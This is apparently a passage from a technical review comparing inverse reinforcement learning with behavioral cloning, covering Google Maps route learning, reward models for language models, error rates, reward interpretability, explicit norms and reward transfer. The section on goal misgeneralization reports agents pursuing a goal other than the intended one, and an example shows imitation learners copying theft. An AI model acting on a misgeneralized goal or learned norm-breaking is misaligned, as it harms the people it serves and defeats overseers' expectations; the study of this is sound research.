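If a prediction and an update count equally, the reward initially takes 90 million more operations than the clone but saves 9.5 million with each change, so its total is lower from the tenth change on. Counting human time may put the reward ahead much sooner. At 15 minutes per trip, 500 new demonstrations take 125 hours, which are worth far more than the computation in either column.

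That saving depends on the reward having a feature for whatever changed and on someone picking the new weight. A company that wants robots to be stricter about the zone still has to decide whether a minute there should count as five ordinary minutes or fifty, and it may need new demonstrations to find out. The clone's figure of 500 trips is an upper limit, because an engineer may be able to adjust an existing network with far fewer.

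### Two hundred million road segments

Google Maps has to choose routes between any two places on a worldwide road network, so the resources needed for fitting, acting and reuse all matter. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) used 110 million recorded trips to learn a reward for a road graph with 200 million states. Each destination requires separate planning. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026), a review of models of travel behavior, lists this repeated planning among the main limitations of such models at scale.

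Training took 1.4 years of computing time on a single graphics processor, which Google spread over a large cluster. It would have taken much longer without several shortcuts:

- They divided the map into regions and trained a separate reward for each, in parallel.
- They merged road segments that lead to only one other segment, and split junctions with many exits so that the data fit more compactly in memory. Together these changes made training 2.7 times as fast.
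- They started each backward pass from the reward of the best path to the destination, which a standard route-finding algorithm computes cheaply. This made the maximum-entropy method 16% faster.
- They used the full maximum-entropy model only for the first ten steps from the recorded route and assumed the best path after that. This trained 70% faster than the standard method.

None of these three speed-ups noticeably reduced accuracy, and the ten-step version was slightly more accurate than the full model. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may plan in a similar way, weighing all nearby options and approximating the rest.

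The learned reward reproduced 49.6% of drivers' routes exactly, compared with 42.8% for the fastest route adjusted by hand-tuned penalties. But the reward that achieved this is not a short list of weights. In nine test cities, Barnes and colleagues compared several kinds of reward, and the results for driving were:

| Reward | Learned parameters, worldwide | Routes matched exactly |
|---|---|---|
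| Fastest route | none | 40.3% |
| Fastest route with hand-tuned penalties | none | 42.7% |
| Weighted sum of features | 3,900 | 45.5% |
| Neural network on features | 144,000 | 46.3% |
| A separate number for every road connection | 360 million | 49.3% |
| Neural network plus a number for every connection | 360 million | 50.3% |

The weighted sum of features gained 2.8 percentage points over the hand-tuned penalties, and the largest model gained 7.6. Much of the improvement therefore came from rewards learned for individual road segments rather than for general features. Some of these rewards correct errors in the map. In Nottingham, for example, the map marked a road as private because it has a gate, but the gate is never closed, and the model learned a large positive reward for that segment.

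Barnes and colleagues argue that cloning would have been impractical, partly because the policy would be too large. A policy needs separate probabilities for every destination, as Ziebart and colleagues also point out for taxi routes. In the small delivery problem, a table of rewards has 5,000 numbers, while a table for a policy has 5 million if every state can be a destination. On the road graph, the policy's table would be 200 million times as large as the reward's. But nobody would store such a table. A neural policy can take the destination as an input and use the same parameters for all destinations, and the table sizes don't show how large that network would have to be.

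The other part, about serving requests, is more convincing. The reward of a road segment doesn't depend on where the trip is going, so Google can compute every segment's reward once, store the results, prepare shortcuts through the network in advance and answer each request with a fast graph search. A cloned policy would have to run at every segment of every requested route, and the average drive in the data has about 100 segments. Tran and colleagues also object that a neural policy can be accurate at each junction and still fail to reach the destination. A graph search avoids this problem because it finds a route whenever one exists.

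Barnes and colleagues never trained a clone, so their results show that a learned reward beats hand-tuned penalties, but not how it compares with a good neural policy. Their case also favors a reward unusually strongly, because a map gives the dynamics, planning on it is a solved problem, and millions of people send the same system new destinations every day.

### Whether a reward needs fewer examples

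Demonstrations often cost more than computation, so the planning might be worthwhile if learning a reward took fewer of them. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) examined this for language models, using preferences instead of demonstrations. A person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. A developer can fit a policy to these choices directly, for example with direct preference optimization (DPO), or train a reward model on them, use it to score newly generated answers, and train the policy on the scores. The second method usually gives better results in practice, which is odd because the reward model learns only from the same choices.

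Swamy and colleagues first prove that, under ideal conditions, the longer route gains nothing. The proof uses the fact that policies and rewards can stand in for each other. If a policy takes B 80% of the time and A 20% of the time, we can define a reward as the logarithm of each probability, which gives −0.22 for B and −1.61 for A. An agent that follows the maximum-entropy rule with this reward makes B e^(1.39) = 4 times as likely as A, which is the original policy. Both routes also use the same formula for the data. The probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is

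e^r(1) / (e^r(1) + e^r(2)),

where r is either the reward model's score or the logarithm of the policy's probability. Now suppose that the reward models under consideration are exactly the ones that the policies can express. Both routes then search the same set for the best fit to the same data, and they end at the same policy.

The theorem assumes perfect optimization and, in its simplest form, no penalty for moving away from the original model. A second version includes that penalty but also assumes that the best policies are among the candidates. Generating new answers doesn't help either, because the reward model scores them without any new human preferences.

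The experiments contradicted the theorem. Swamy and colleagues trained models to write summaries, keeping the two routes as similar as possible by using the same data, starting model and training method (DPO) for both. On the longer route, the policy wrote 25 summaries for each text, the reward model ranked them, and the top and bottom summaries became a new training pair. GPT-4o judged the results, and the longer route's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher. The gap stayed about the same when the researchers trained on smaller fractions of the data. A round of training with the reward model also improved a policy that DPO had already trained on the same preferences.

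They then considered five explanations from earlier work or of their own:

| Possible explanation | Evidence against it as the whole story |
|---|---|
| Fresh samples from the policy are valuable in themselves | Their scores come from a model trained on the old data, so they contain no new information about people's preferences |
| The direct route fails to keep the policy near the original model | Both routes used the same penalty, and the gap remained |
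| The extra samples make optimization easier | Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely helped |
| Reward models benefit from more varied data | Training with a reward still helped when all the data came from one policy |
| Reward models work better on unfamiliar answers | They were also more accurate on familiar ones, which leaves the cause unexplained |

Swamy and colleagues favor Ng and Russell's old explanation, that a reward is simpler than the policy it leads to. They do not claim to have ruled out these other explanations, and say that some of them probably contribute.

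### The argument that a reward is simpler

Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, as Swamy and colleagues illustrate with a maze. The reward can be learned from a few paths that reach the goal without crossing a wall, marked as better than everything else. Learning the policy requires examples that determine the best direction in every cell.

This argument is easy to accept when the reward has two weights and the policy is a large network. In the summarization experiments, however, both were networks of the same kind and size, so the usual rule of counting candidates implies that they should need the same amount of data. Swamy and colleagues answer that large networks tend to learn simple functions from few examples, even when they could represent complicated ones. If good summaries follow a simple rule, the reward model will learn something close to it early. Training on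 that reward then leads only to policies that suit a simple rule, while training the policy directly requires searching among all policies.

Learning a policy can be harder than learning a reward, even though a policy can always stand in for a reward, as in the example with the logarithms. The logarithms of a policy's probabilities behave like a Q-function, which scores an action by its immediate reward plus the rewards that follow from it. Computing a Q-function from a reward takes planning, so a method that fits the policy directly has to learn the results of that planning from the data. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* makes a related criticism of IRL methods that avoid the planning loop by learning a Q-function, which is that they have to learn how the environment behaves and then subtract it again to get the reward.

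Swamy and colleagues had reward models of different sizes pick the best of several summaries. A reward model much smaller than the policy did almost as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one did no better. This suggests that a small network is enough to judge summaries, though it doesn't show how large a network has to be to write them.

The second kind is stronger because the hypothesis could have failed. If the advantage comes from judging being easier than writing, it should disappear when the two are equally hard. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two experiments. In the first, the model wrote two-word summaries, which leave almost nothing to plan, and going through a reward improved the win rate by about one percentage point at most. In the second, the score was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a summary appear in the same order in a summary written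 by a person. A judge that has learned to apply this score must in effect know the person's summary, and a writer who knew it could copy it. Here going through a reward gave no improvement, although the policy could still improve, since a second pass of direct training raised the score slightly.

These tests also changed other things. GPT-4o, instead of people, supplied the preferences for the two-word summaries, and any method has less room to improve a two-word summary. Still, the advantage disappeared in two quite different tests, and none of the other five explanations predicts that.

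All of this evidence concerns preferences. Swamy and colleagues remark that their formulation is not specific to preferences and that a similar argument applies to supervised fine-tuning, the form of cloning that language model developers use. The one result they prove directly about demonstrations concerns SPIN, a method that treats a demonstration as the preferred answer and the model's own attempt as the rejected one. They show that the average update in a simple version of SPIN is exactly that of plain supervised fine-tuning, so generating the attempts takes extra computation without changing the average update. This holds whether or not the reward and policy classes match. They cite other researchers' studies as evidence that a learned reward can help with demonstrations, but add no experiment of their own. The difference between the two kinds of data could matter, because only a preference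 includes a worse answer for comparison.

### How fast the error falls

For demonstrations, the most direct comparison is theoretical. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study rewards that are weighted sums of d features, fitted with a maximum-entropy method. The method chooses the weights w that minimize

J*(w) − w · (the demonstrator's average feature totals).

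J*(w) is the best score any policy can get under the weights w, including a bonus for randomness. The second term is the demonstrator's score under the same weights, so the method searches for weights that leave the demonstrator the least to gain by changing policy. For the courier's one-step choices, J* is the logarithm of Z, and the formula gives the same weights as the maximum-entropy loop.

This loss is convex, so it has no false low points where a search could get stuck, and small steps downhill lead to the best weights from any starting point. It is convex even when actions have random results. In that case, the more obvious approach of choosing the weights that make the recorded actions most probable is not guaranteed to be convex. Convexity makes the search reliable, but each step still takes a lot of computation because it requires solving the planning problem.

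Earlier guarantees for IRL had the error falling as 1/√n with n demonstrations, but Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that it falls as 1/n. They measure error by the divergence between the trips of the demonstrator and those of the learned policy, which is zero when both policies give every trip the same probability. They also prove that no method can estimate the weights at a faster rate when the dynamics are deterministic and the demonstrator fits the model. For the courier's two weights, the expected divergence under standard theory is about 1/n once n is large, which is 0.01 after 100 recorded days and 0.001 after 1,000.

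The *squared* error in the weights falls as 1/n, so ten times as many days make the typical error only about three times smaller. The upper bound on the shortfall in reward also shrinks only as 1/√n, because the model assumes a demonstrator who acts partly at random. Cloning such a demonstrator gives the same rate.

The theorem requires data that can distinguish between different weights. The courier's records with only A-or-B days fail this condition. It does not require the demonstrator to fit the model perfectly, but if she doesn't, the method approaches the best approximation the features allow, and more data will not remove the remaining error.

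For a cloned policy that computes its probabilities from a weighted sum of d features, Foster and colleagues' analysis also gives an error of order d/n. IRL uses the dynamics and cloning does not, but this does not improve the rate, so one method can need less data than the other only if its d is smaller. If five features describe what the courier wants but a policy needs 500 to describe what she does, IRL reaches the same divergence with about a hundredth of the demonstrations. If she takes whichever route the dispatcher lists first, a policy needs one feature, and no reward based on minutes and pedestrian zones can reproduce her behavior. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour recommend choosing between the methods on this basis when computation is no concern. They ran no experiments, so it is still an open question how often real tasks combine a simple reward with a complicated policy.

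They also describe a case in which IRL can do better than the shared rate suggests. If the agent is judged by a weighted sum of the chosen features, it only needs to match the demonstrator's feature totals and can ignore details of her behavior that a clone would have to learn from the data.

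## Whether the agent's goal can be traced

Advocates of rewards on named features also argue that people can trace what such an agent does. "Traceability" can mean at least four abilities, and a system may have some of them without the others:

- reading the weights, to learn how strongly the courier robot avoids the pedestrian zone in general;
- explaining one decision, such as why it took a particular route this morning;
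- predicting the effect of a change, such as a longer pedestrian street or a new weight;
- holding the robot to a stated norm, such as a ban on pedestrian streets at lunchtime.

### Explaining one choice of route

Suppose the robot uses the weights inferred from the courier's records, about −0.203 per minute and a further −0.549 per pedestrian minute. Back in the courier's own town, it has to choose between two new routes. Route D takes 9 minutes, 1 of them in the zone. Route E takes 13 minutes and avoids the zone. With unrounded weights, the scores are:

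| | Route D | Route E | D minus E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total minutes | −1.825 | −2.636 | +0.811 |
| Pedestrian minutes | −0.549 | 0 | −0.549 |
| Score | −2.374 | −2.636 | +0.262 |

A robot that always takes the higher score takes D. One that chooses with the probabilities of the maximum-entropy model takes D about 57% of the time. D has the advantage because the four minutes saved outweigh the one minute in the zone, as the last column shows. The first column alone would be misleading, because total minutes make up more than three quarters of D's score, but the robot would spend most of those minutes even if it took E.

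An engineer can use the same numbers to predict how a change would affect the planner's choice. If 2 of D's 9 minutes were in the zone, D would score −2.923 and E would win. E would start to win at about a minute and a half. Doubling the weight on pedestrian minutes would also make E win. The engineer can check both predictions by running the planner again.

A policy can sometimes give the same explanation. This task has only one step, so a cloned policy that calculates its probabilities from the same weighted sum is the same model. In a task with many steps, explaining a turn requires both the reward and a forecast of the rest of the trip. If the robot's map is out of date and D now takes 15 minutes, the table still correctly explains the robot's choice, even though the choice was bad.

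The table also doesn't show why a pedestrian minute subtracts 0.549 points. The courier may dislike disturbing people, or the weight may stand in for a missing feature such as cobbles.

### Weights are not importance scores

The size of a weight depends on the units and on how the engineer divides up the trip. If the company recorded trip length in seconds, its weight would be −0.0034, and the weight on pedestrian minutes would look more than 160 times as large, though every decision would stay the same. If the engineer replaced "total minutes" with "minutes outside the zone", the zone's weight would become −0.752, because it would then include the weight on time itself.

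Ratios are safer to interpret. In the original version, the robot accepts up to 2.7 extra minutes to avoid one pedestrian minute, whatever the units. Transport researchers use similar ratios to estimate how much people value their time. Tran and colleagues warn that inferring people's preferences from such a model requires the right set of alternatives, a correct formula and a fixed scale. They add that a reward that reproduces today's trips may not predict how travelers respond to a toll or a closed road, and there is little evidence from real interventions.

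That warning applies more to the courier than to the robot. If the weights don't match what the courier values, they will mispredict what she does, but they still predict what the robot does because the robot plans with them.

Shaping terms, such as the canceling bonus and penalty for Market Square, can also make individual numbers misleading. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) partly addresses this by searching the rewards that differ only by shaping for one that is easier to read, and showing people that version. The simpler version ranks policies the same way as the original reward.

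### Adding names to a neural reward

A neural network that computes a reward from raw input provides no table of what contributed to the reward, and its parameters are as hard to interpret as a cloned policy's. One option is to explain it by example. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) shows the user a stretch of behavior, an altered version of it, and the average reward of each. The user can see which version gets the higher average reward, but has to guess how far the pattern applies to other behavior.

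Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, instead added named concepts to a neural reward. They used an experimental car from Motional. Its planner considers 146 candidate paths, and a network scores each one by how closely it resembles human driving. The network learned this reward by IRL from 80 hours of expert driving. The car follows the highest-scoring path, so the reward directly determines its choice, but nobody could interpret the original reward.

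The researchers replaced the network's last layer with two new ones. One estimates the probabilities of eight or ten concepts, such as "close to another vehicle", and the other computes the reward from those estimates alone. They trained the concept layer on labeled driving data and trained the reward layer to pick the same paths as the original planner. In simulation, driving performance changed by less than 1%.

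They then tested the car on a closed course and a private lot, with a safety driver who could see the concept readings. Three events stood out:

- The car kept stopping near a pickup and drop-off zone, and the driver assumed that the zone was the reason. The display showed "close to another vehicle". When the driver moved the car away from some parked cars, that reading fell and the car drove on.
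- The car braked beside a traffic cone. The display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", though no vehicle was there. After the researchers removed the cone, the car braked in the same place with a similar reading.
- The car always stopped for a cyclist, but the reading for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver became more cautious and started the tests from lower speeds. The researchers later found that the planner lacked suitable inputs for cyclists and had chosen paths that would have hit this one. A separate, rule-based safety system had stopped the car.

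In an online study, 120 people watched videos of these events. Half saw the car's explanation, and the rest saw only a general statement that the car had learned from human experts. People who saw the explanations agreed less with the driver's mistaken first guess (3.37 against 5.46 on a scale from 1 to 7, p < 0.001).

That large effect shows that people abandoned a wrong theory, but not that they could predict what the car would do next. The concept names were also unreliable. On held-out data, only 23% of the cases that the network assigned to a concept belonged to it, and for "close to another vehicle" the figure was 10%. The car drove almost as before despite these errors, so the concept values probably carry information that their names don't describe. The parked-car event is even weaker evidence, because the car was running a variant that displayed the concepts but did not use them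 in the reward.

Kenny and colleagues left a fourth, more worrying event out of their main results. The car braked and the display again showed "approaching stopped vehicle", but later analysis found that the path generator had failed and the concept had not caused the braking. The explanation still moved the online participants away from the driver's first guess, so people can find an explanation convincing even when it gives the wrong cause.

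### Rewards written as code

A program can state its conditions openly, which is the idea behind GRACE, the system in which Sapora and colleagues have a language model write the reward. It works as follows:

1. The language model reads some demonstrations and writes several candidate rewards in Python.
2. The system scores each candidate by how well it separates states in the demonstrations from other states, which at first come from random behavior.
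3. The language model rewrites candidates, more often the better ones. It receives the code, examples of states that the code scored badly, and the rewards it gave them. The system keeps the best versions and repeats this for up to 100 generations.
4. For some tasks, an agent then trains on the best reward. Its behavior joins the negative examples, and the search starts again.

The score in step 2 is

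f(r) = average of log D(s) over demonstrated states + average of log(1 − D(s)) over the others,

where D(s) = e^r(s) / (e^r(s) + π(a | s)) and π(a | s) is the probability that the agent's current policy gives to its action. If that probability is 0.5, a reward of 2 makes D about 0.94 and a reward of −2 makes it about 0.21. A good candidate therefore gives demonstrated states high rewards and all other states low ones.

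Sapora and colleagues tested the method on four simulated robots, repeating step 4 ten times for each. One robot took about 2,000 calls to the language model on average. They compared the results with AIRL and GAIL, each given 200 demonstrations. GAIL trains a network to distinguish the agent's behavior from the expert's, and rewards the agent when the network classifies its behavior as the expert's. The table shows the average true reward of the trained agents.

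| Robot | Trained on the true reward | GRACE with GPT-4o | GRACE with Qwen3-Coder | GAIL | AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,212 | 2,143 | 2,106 | 2,056 | 2,028 |
| Walker | 2,675 | 2,072 | 2,229 | 1,982 | 2,108 |
| Ant | 6,239 | 5,707 | 6,085 | 5,521 | 4,308 |
| Humanoid | 6,455 | 5,809 | 5,921 | 6,521 | 6,512 |

The code rewards did about as well as the neural rewards on the first three robots, and clearly better than AIRL on Ant. They did worse on Humanoid, which has the most complicated state. The researchers suspect that the language model has trouble reasoning over long lists of numbers. On a set of small maze tasks, where states contain objects such as keys and doors, a single code reward for all the tasks led to 92% success with 8 demonstrations per task, compared with 31% for GAIL with 2,000.

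So writing the reward as code need not reduce performance much, but the paper does not test whether people understand the code. The printed examples vary a lot. One, a reward for setting a timer on an Android phone, gives 0.2 points for opening the timer tab, up to 0.7 more for entering the right digits in order, and 100 once the whole time is correct. According to a comment in the code, this counts as success even if the timer hasn't started. A user who wants the timer running can spot this before any agent trains on the reward.

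The reward for Hopper, a one-legged robot, is much harder to follow. It identifies its inputs only by number, as in "feature 0". According to one comment, negative values of feature 0 earn a bonus. But that line adds twice the feature's negative value, which lowers the reward, and a later line lowers it further. In all, a value of −1 lowers the reward by 2.5 points, while a value of +1 lowers it by 2. An engineer who read only the comments would get the sign wrong. One who read the code could find the mistake, which would be very hard to do in a neural network, but still wouldn't know what feature 0 measures.

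Clear code can still be incomplete. In a task that required opening two doors in a particular order, the language model often wrote a reward that ignored the order. Sapora and colleagues say that adding a suitable counterexample easily fixes such errors, but someone has to notice them first, and readable code makes them easier to notice.

### Testing a reward through its explanations

*Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) turns this kind of checking into a procedure. In its main example, a self-driving car has records of drivers stopping for people who are walking dogs, but no record of a dog on its own. The records fit a reward for stopping only when a person and a dog appear together, but they also fit a reward for stopping for any person or any dog. Only the second reward makes the car stop for a stray dog.

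A tester picks a situation from the records, and the system shows how much each feature contributes to its reward there. If the dog contributes little by itself, the tester rejects the explanation. The system then shows an explanation from another reward that also fits the records, and the tester picks the better of the two. The system discards the rewards that conflict with that choice and repeats the process until the tester accepts every explanation. The tester can find the fault in a familiar situation, without having to think of a stray dog.

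When the reward is a weighted sum, its most direct explanation is the list of weights. A tester who could supply the correct list would determine the reward in one step, but would hardly need the records. It is easier to choose between two explanations. If the explanations pointed in random directions, each choice would eliminate half of the remaining rewards on average, so seven choices would eliminate about 99%. Real explanations are not random, and the experiments used 64 choices for weighted sums and 256 for neural rewards.

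The procedure worked well in five simulated tasks. In the dog task, it reduced the average penalty from 4.19 to 2.01, where 2.00 was the best possible. More of the original data would not have produced this improvement. For weighted sums, accuracy in new situations stopped improving after 128 recorded trips because further trips from the same source had the same gaps.

The type of explanation mattered a great deal. A saliency map shows how strongly a feature affects the reward but not in which direction, so a tester who saw only saliency maps could confirm that dogs mattered but not that hitting one was bad. With only these maps, the average penalty in the dog task rose to 15.6.

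Mahmud and colleagues report no human participants, and their analysis assumes that the tester always answers correctly. People may respond to explanations less reliably. In a user study for *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot told people which feature it didn't understand and asked them to demonstrate it. Across 216 demonstrations, people who heard the feature's name concentrated on that feature and were less careful about the others. A learner that treated those demonstrations as complete examples of good behavior could improve its weight for that feature and make its other weights worse.

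### Agents that learn something other than their reward

The agents discussed so far use the reward to make each decision. A planner compares the scores of its options, so the scores explain its choice among them. Many other agents are trained on a reward but afterwards run only the resulting policy. These agents no longer use the reward when they act, and the policy may have learned a different goal that happened to earn the same score in training.

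*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level, must avoid enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers placed it elsewhere, the agent still ran skillfully to the end and usually ignored the coin. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them for the wrong goal.

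The reward was easy to read because it had only one term, for coins, and that term was correct. Yet an engineer who read it would have predicted the wrong behavior. The agent also had a second network, the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimates were highest next to the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent kept running right and passed through it all 114 times it got there, so the critic's estimates didn't predict its behavior either.

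A success rate alone can hide the problem. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59% of the new levels, but a baseline agent got it in 56%, so the trained agent probably reached most of its coins by accident.

More varied training helps a lot. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), placing the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough. But an engineer has to realize that the coin's position needs to vary. Otherwise, the only safe assumption is that a trained policy's goal is unknown until someone changes the features one at a time and watches what the agent does.

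### Policies that people can read

If the agent runs a trained policy, another solution is to make the policy itself readable. *Explaining by Imitating* (Hüyük, Tekin and colleagues, 2023) applied this approach to doctors' decisions about whether to order an MRI scan for a patient with possible Alzheimer's disease. The data cover 1,737 patients with visits every six months.

Their model has two parts. One tracks the doctor's belief, meaning the probabilities that the patient is healthy, mildly impaired or has dementia, and learns from the data how each test result changes it. The other assigns each action a a point μₐ in the space of possible beliefs. If the doctor's current belief is b, the probability of action a is proportional to

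e^(−η‖b − μₐ‖²),

so the action with the nearest point is the most likely, and η sets how consistent the doctor is. In a simplified case with only two diagnoses, if the point for "order a scan" is at a 70% chance of impairment and the point for "don't order" is at 30%, doctors start to favor scanning at 50%.

This made individual decisions easy to examine. For 6.5% of patients, near-certainty of decline came right after a late scan, which suggests that the doctors could have ordered the scan earlier. About 19% of scans may have been unnecessary, since no result would have changed the estimated belief much. The model matched the doctors' actions about as well as a neural network trained by behavioral cloning, and better than two IRL methods.

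Hüyük and colleagues argue that rewards are a poor way to explain single actions. A reward describes the whole task, so using it to explain one action, such as today's scan, requires solving a planning problem. When they showed nine clinicians a reward function and a policy's decision boundaries, seven preferred the decision boundaries. The objection is strong for long tasks. It doesn't apply to the choice between D and E, but only because that trip is a single decision.

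Still, nine people's preferences are weak evidence of how well they understand the model. A stricter test would have them use it. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes an earlier study of this kind, in which people watched an agent and then had to identify its best course of action. A decision boundary shows when doctors order a scan but not what they weigh against it. If scans became half as expensive, the old boundary wouldn't show where the new one should be.

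Researchers can also fit a reward to an existing policy just to describe it. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-Offs in Language Models*, asked language models what a speaker would say about something like a friend's bad cake. The models chose among eight remarks, such as calling the cake "not amazing". The researchers assumed that the probability of a remark grows exponentially with a weighted sum of three utilities: informing the friend, making the friend feel good, and appearing to balance honesty and kindness in a particular way. They then estimated the weights from the models' choices.

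Telling the models to be informative or to be kind shifted the weights as expected. On choices held back from the fitting, the average squared error was 0.03, compared with 0.06 for random weights. The weights are therefore a useful summary of how a model behaves, but this doesn't show that the model calculates a sum with them. Likewise, the courier's weights can describe her behavior without showing how she decides. They cause decisions only in a robot that plans with them.

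### Holding an agent to a norm

Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) argue in *Value Alignment or Misalignment* that IRL leaves out much of what accountability requires. When people judge an action, they ask what the agent intended, what its reasons were, which norms applied and what it would have done in other circumstances. A robot standing in line, for example, should be able to explain that it wants a ticket, or that this is how lines work. In their view, a system that only infers preferences from behavior has no rules or reasons that anyone can look up and correct.

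A learner that copies behavior can also copy the ethics behind it. In one of the paper's examples, an agent in a shop can buy a trinket for $30 or steal it. The trinket is worth $60 to the agent, and the agent loses 100 points if caught stealing. Buying earns 30 points and stealing earns 60 minus 100 times the chance of getting caught, so stealing scores higher whenever that chance is below 30%, and a learner that imitates such agents will learn to steal.

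Their technical objection concerns norms that depend on the past. Suppose the robot must ask for a signature after a stop at the pharmacy but not after a stop at the bakery. If the recorded state at the customer's door doesn't include the last stop, no reward on states and actions can single out the correct behavior. The same limit applies to the earlier example of a robot that had to alternate between routes A and B.

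Arnold and colleagues explain why recording where the robot came from is not a general solution. To cover every conceivable norm, the state would have to include the robot's whole history, so no state would ever recur and the learner could not generalize. If the state includes only the relevant history, someone has to decide what is relevant, because IRL doesn't. Code can help, because the rewards in GRACE can store information during an episode. But the language model still missed the order of the doors, even though its code could have stored it. A cloned policy that is given only the current state has the same problem, so this is not a reason to prefer cloning.

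The complaint that the agent's reasons are missing is too strong for a planner with named features. An engineer can see what the planner weighed, how the alternatives scored and what would have changed its choice, and can edit the weights. The complaint is right about neural rewards, and about norms. A weight can only penalize breaking a norm, so the robot will break it when the benefit is greater. With the courier's weights, the robot spends one minute cutting through the zone whenever that saves more than 2.7 minutes, even at lunchtime, when the city forbids it. The company could increase the penalty, but a large enough saving would still outweigh any finite weight.

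Arnold and colleagues therefore propose a hybrid, in which the agent maximizes its reward only among the actions that best satisfy explicit norms. Under a lunchtime ban, the robot would remove D from its list and take E. It could log that a rule excluded D, which is a different kind of explanation from a low score. Tran and colleagues recommend a similar division for models of travelers, with the feasible actions specified separately from the learned preferences. Motional's test car already kept its rules separate from its learned reward, and the rules stopped it for the cyclist when the learned reward would not have.

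Explicit rules also have limits. The robot can obey the ban only if its map shows where the zone is. Norms can also conflict. Arnold and colleagues give the example of opening a fire hydrant to cool children in a heat wave when a drought has restricted water use. The agent then needs a way to decide which norm matters more, and people will want to trace that decision too.

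## Whether a learned reward carries over to new settings

Suppose the delivery company wants to use its courier's weights in a second town. The robot can measure the new routes, score them and plan again, because the weights represent her preferences separately from the layout of her town.

For a learned reward to carry over, the features have to mean the same thing in both towns, which they don't if pedestrian minutes were a proxy for cobbles. The preference also has to be stable. Tran and colleagues warn that a reward learned from recorded trips can reflect things specific to one city, such as its congestion, the opportunities it offers or faults in its location data. Finally, the demonstrations have to determine the parts of the reward that matter in the new town. Most recent theory is about this last condition.

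### What the demonstrations can reveal

The courier's A-or-B days reveal w₁ − w₂ but nothing about w₁ + w₂. On a plot of the two weights, the records determine the courier's position along one diagonal but not along the other. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "identifiable subspace" for the directions that demonstrations can reveal.

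The company can make some predictions for the second town even with only A-or-B days on record. Suppose route G there takes 11 minutes, 3 of them in a pedestrian zone, and route H takes 14 minutes and avoids the zone. H takes 3 more minutes in total but spends 3 fewer in the zone, so the choice depends only on w₁ − w₂. Every pair of weights that fits the records gives the same prediction, that the courier would take H on 74% of days. If both routes avoid the zone, the choice depends on w₁ alone, and pairs of weights that fit the records equally well can give opposite predictions.

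Villin and colleagues measure how much demonstrations reveal about the reward in a given direction by how strongly the expert's behavior would change if the reward shifted slightly that way. If the change is strong, a few demonstrations are enough, but no number of them will help if the behavior wouldn't change at all.

In tasks with several steps, shaping terms such as the canceling bonus and penalty for Market Square create hidden directions of this kind. Suppose the robot gets the false 5 points for taking Mill Street, which leads into the square. If the city reroutes Mill Street past the square, the robot still collects the 5 points but avoids the penalty that canceled them. Rewards in places the expert could never reach are also hidden, and a new environment may make those places reachable.

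A learner can reduce ambiguity about the reward by watching the same expert under different dynamics. Earlier theory gave a yes-or-no test for whether two environments differ enough to determine the reward, apart from a constant added everywhere, but it assumed the learner knows the expert's exact policy. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) give an example where two environments pass the test but the learner can still fail badly.

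Their expert moves between two rooms and earns a point for each step in room 1. In one environment, chance alone decides the next room, so her actions reveal nothing about her preference. The other is the same except that one action in room 0 makes her slightly more likely to stay there. Her slight reluctance to take that action is the only evidence that she prefers room 1. Suppose she would take it 49% of the time under the true reward and 51% under the reversed reward. The learner would need about 2,500 observed choices before that gap reached two standard errors. With fewer, it could easily return a reward with the wrong sign. An agent following that reward would tend to leave room 1 in a third environment where it can decide whether to stay.

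Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no test with angles between the hidden directions of two environments. Any two environments share one hidden direction, the harmless constant. If the remaining hidden directions are far enough apart, a reward learned from sufficient demonstrations in both environments works under any dynamics. If the hidden directions of the old and new environments almost coincide, demonstrations from the old one are enough to learn a reward that works in the new one.

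Requiring the reward to depend only on the state, not the action, can also determine it up to a constant. This restriction doesn't help in the two-room example, because the true reward and its reverse both depend only on the room.

### Demonstrations from several environments

In a robotics lab, changing the mass or friction of an object takes little effort, while each demonstration requires a skilled operator. Villin and colleagues therefore let the learner choose the environment for each demonstration. Their method first cycles through the available environments until it has a rough estimate of the reward. It then estimates how much more it could learn from each environment and picks the one where it would learn the most. In the courier example, after many A-or-B days, it would pick a B-or-C day.

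They prove that the loss in a new environment has two parts. The first shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on how many environments the learner can choose from. The second comes from directions that none of the available environments reveals, so more demonstrations in those environments cannot reduce it.

In the main experiment, each environment had 20 states and 5 actions. The researchers built sets of ten training environments, collected 100 demonstrations from a simulated expert, and tested the results in 1,000 unseen environments. In a "uniformly diverse" set, every pair was supposed to differ by about the same amount. In an "arbitrarily diverse" set, some pairs differed much more than others. The table gives the loss in the worst of the 1,000 environments, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 runs. RIME trains one policy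 to imitate experts in several environments. Environment design is an earlier method that searches for environments where the current reward estimate is likely to do worst.

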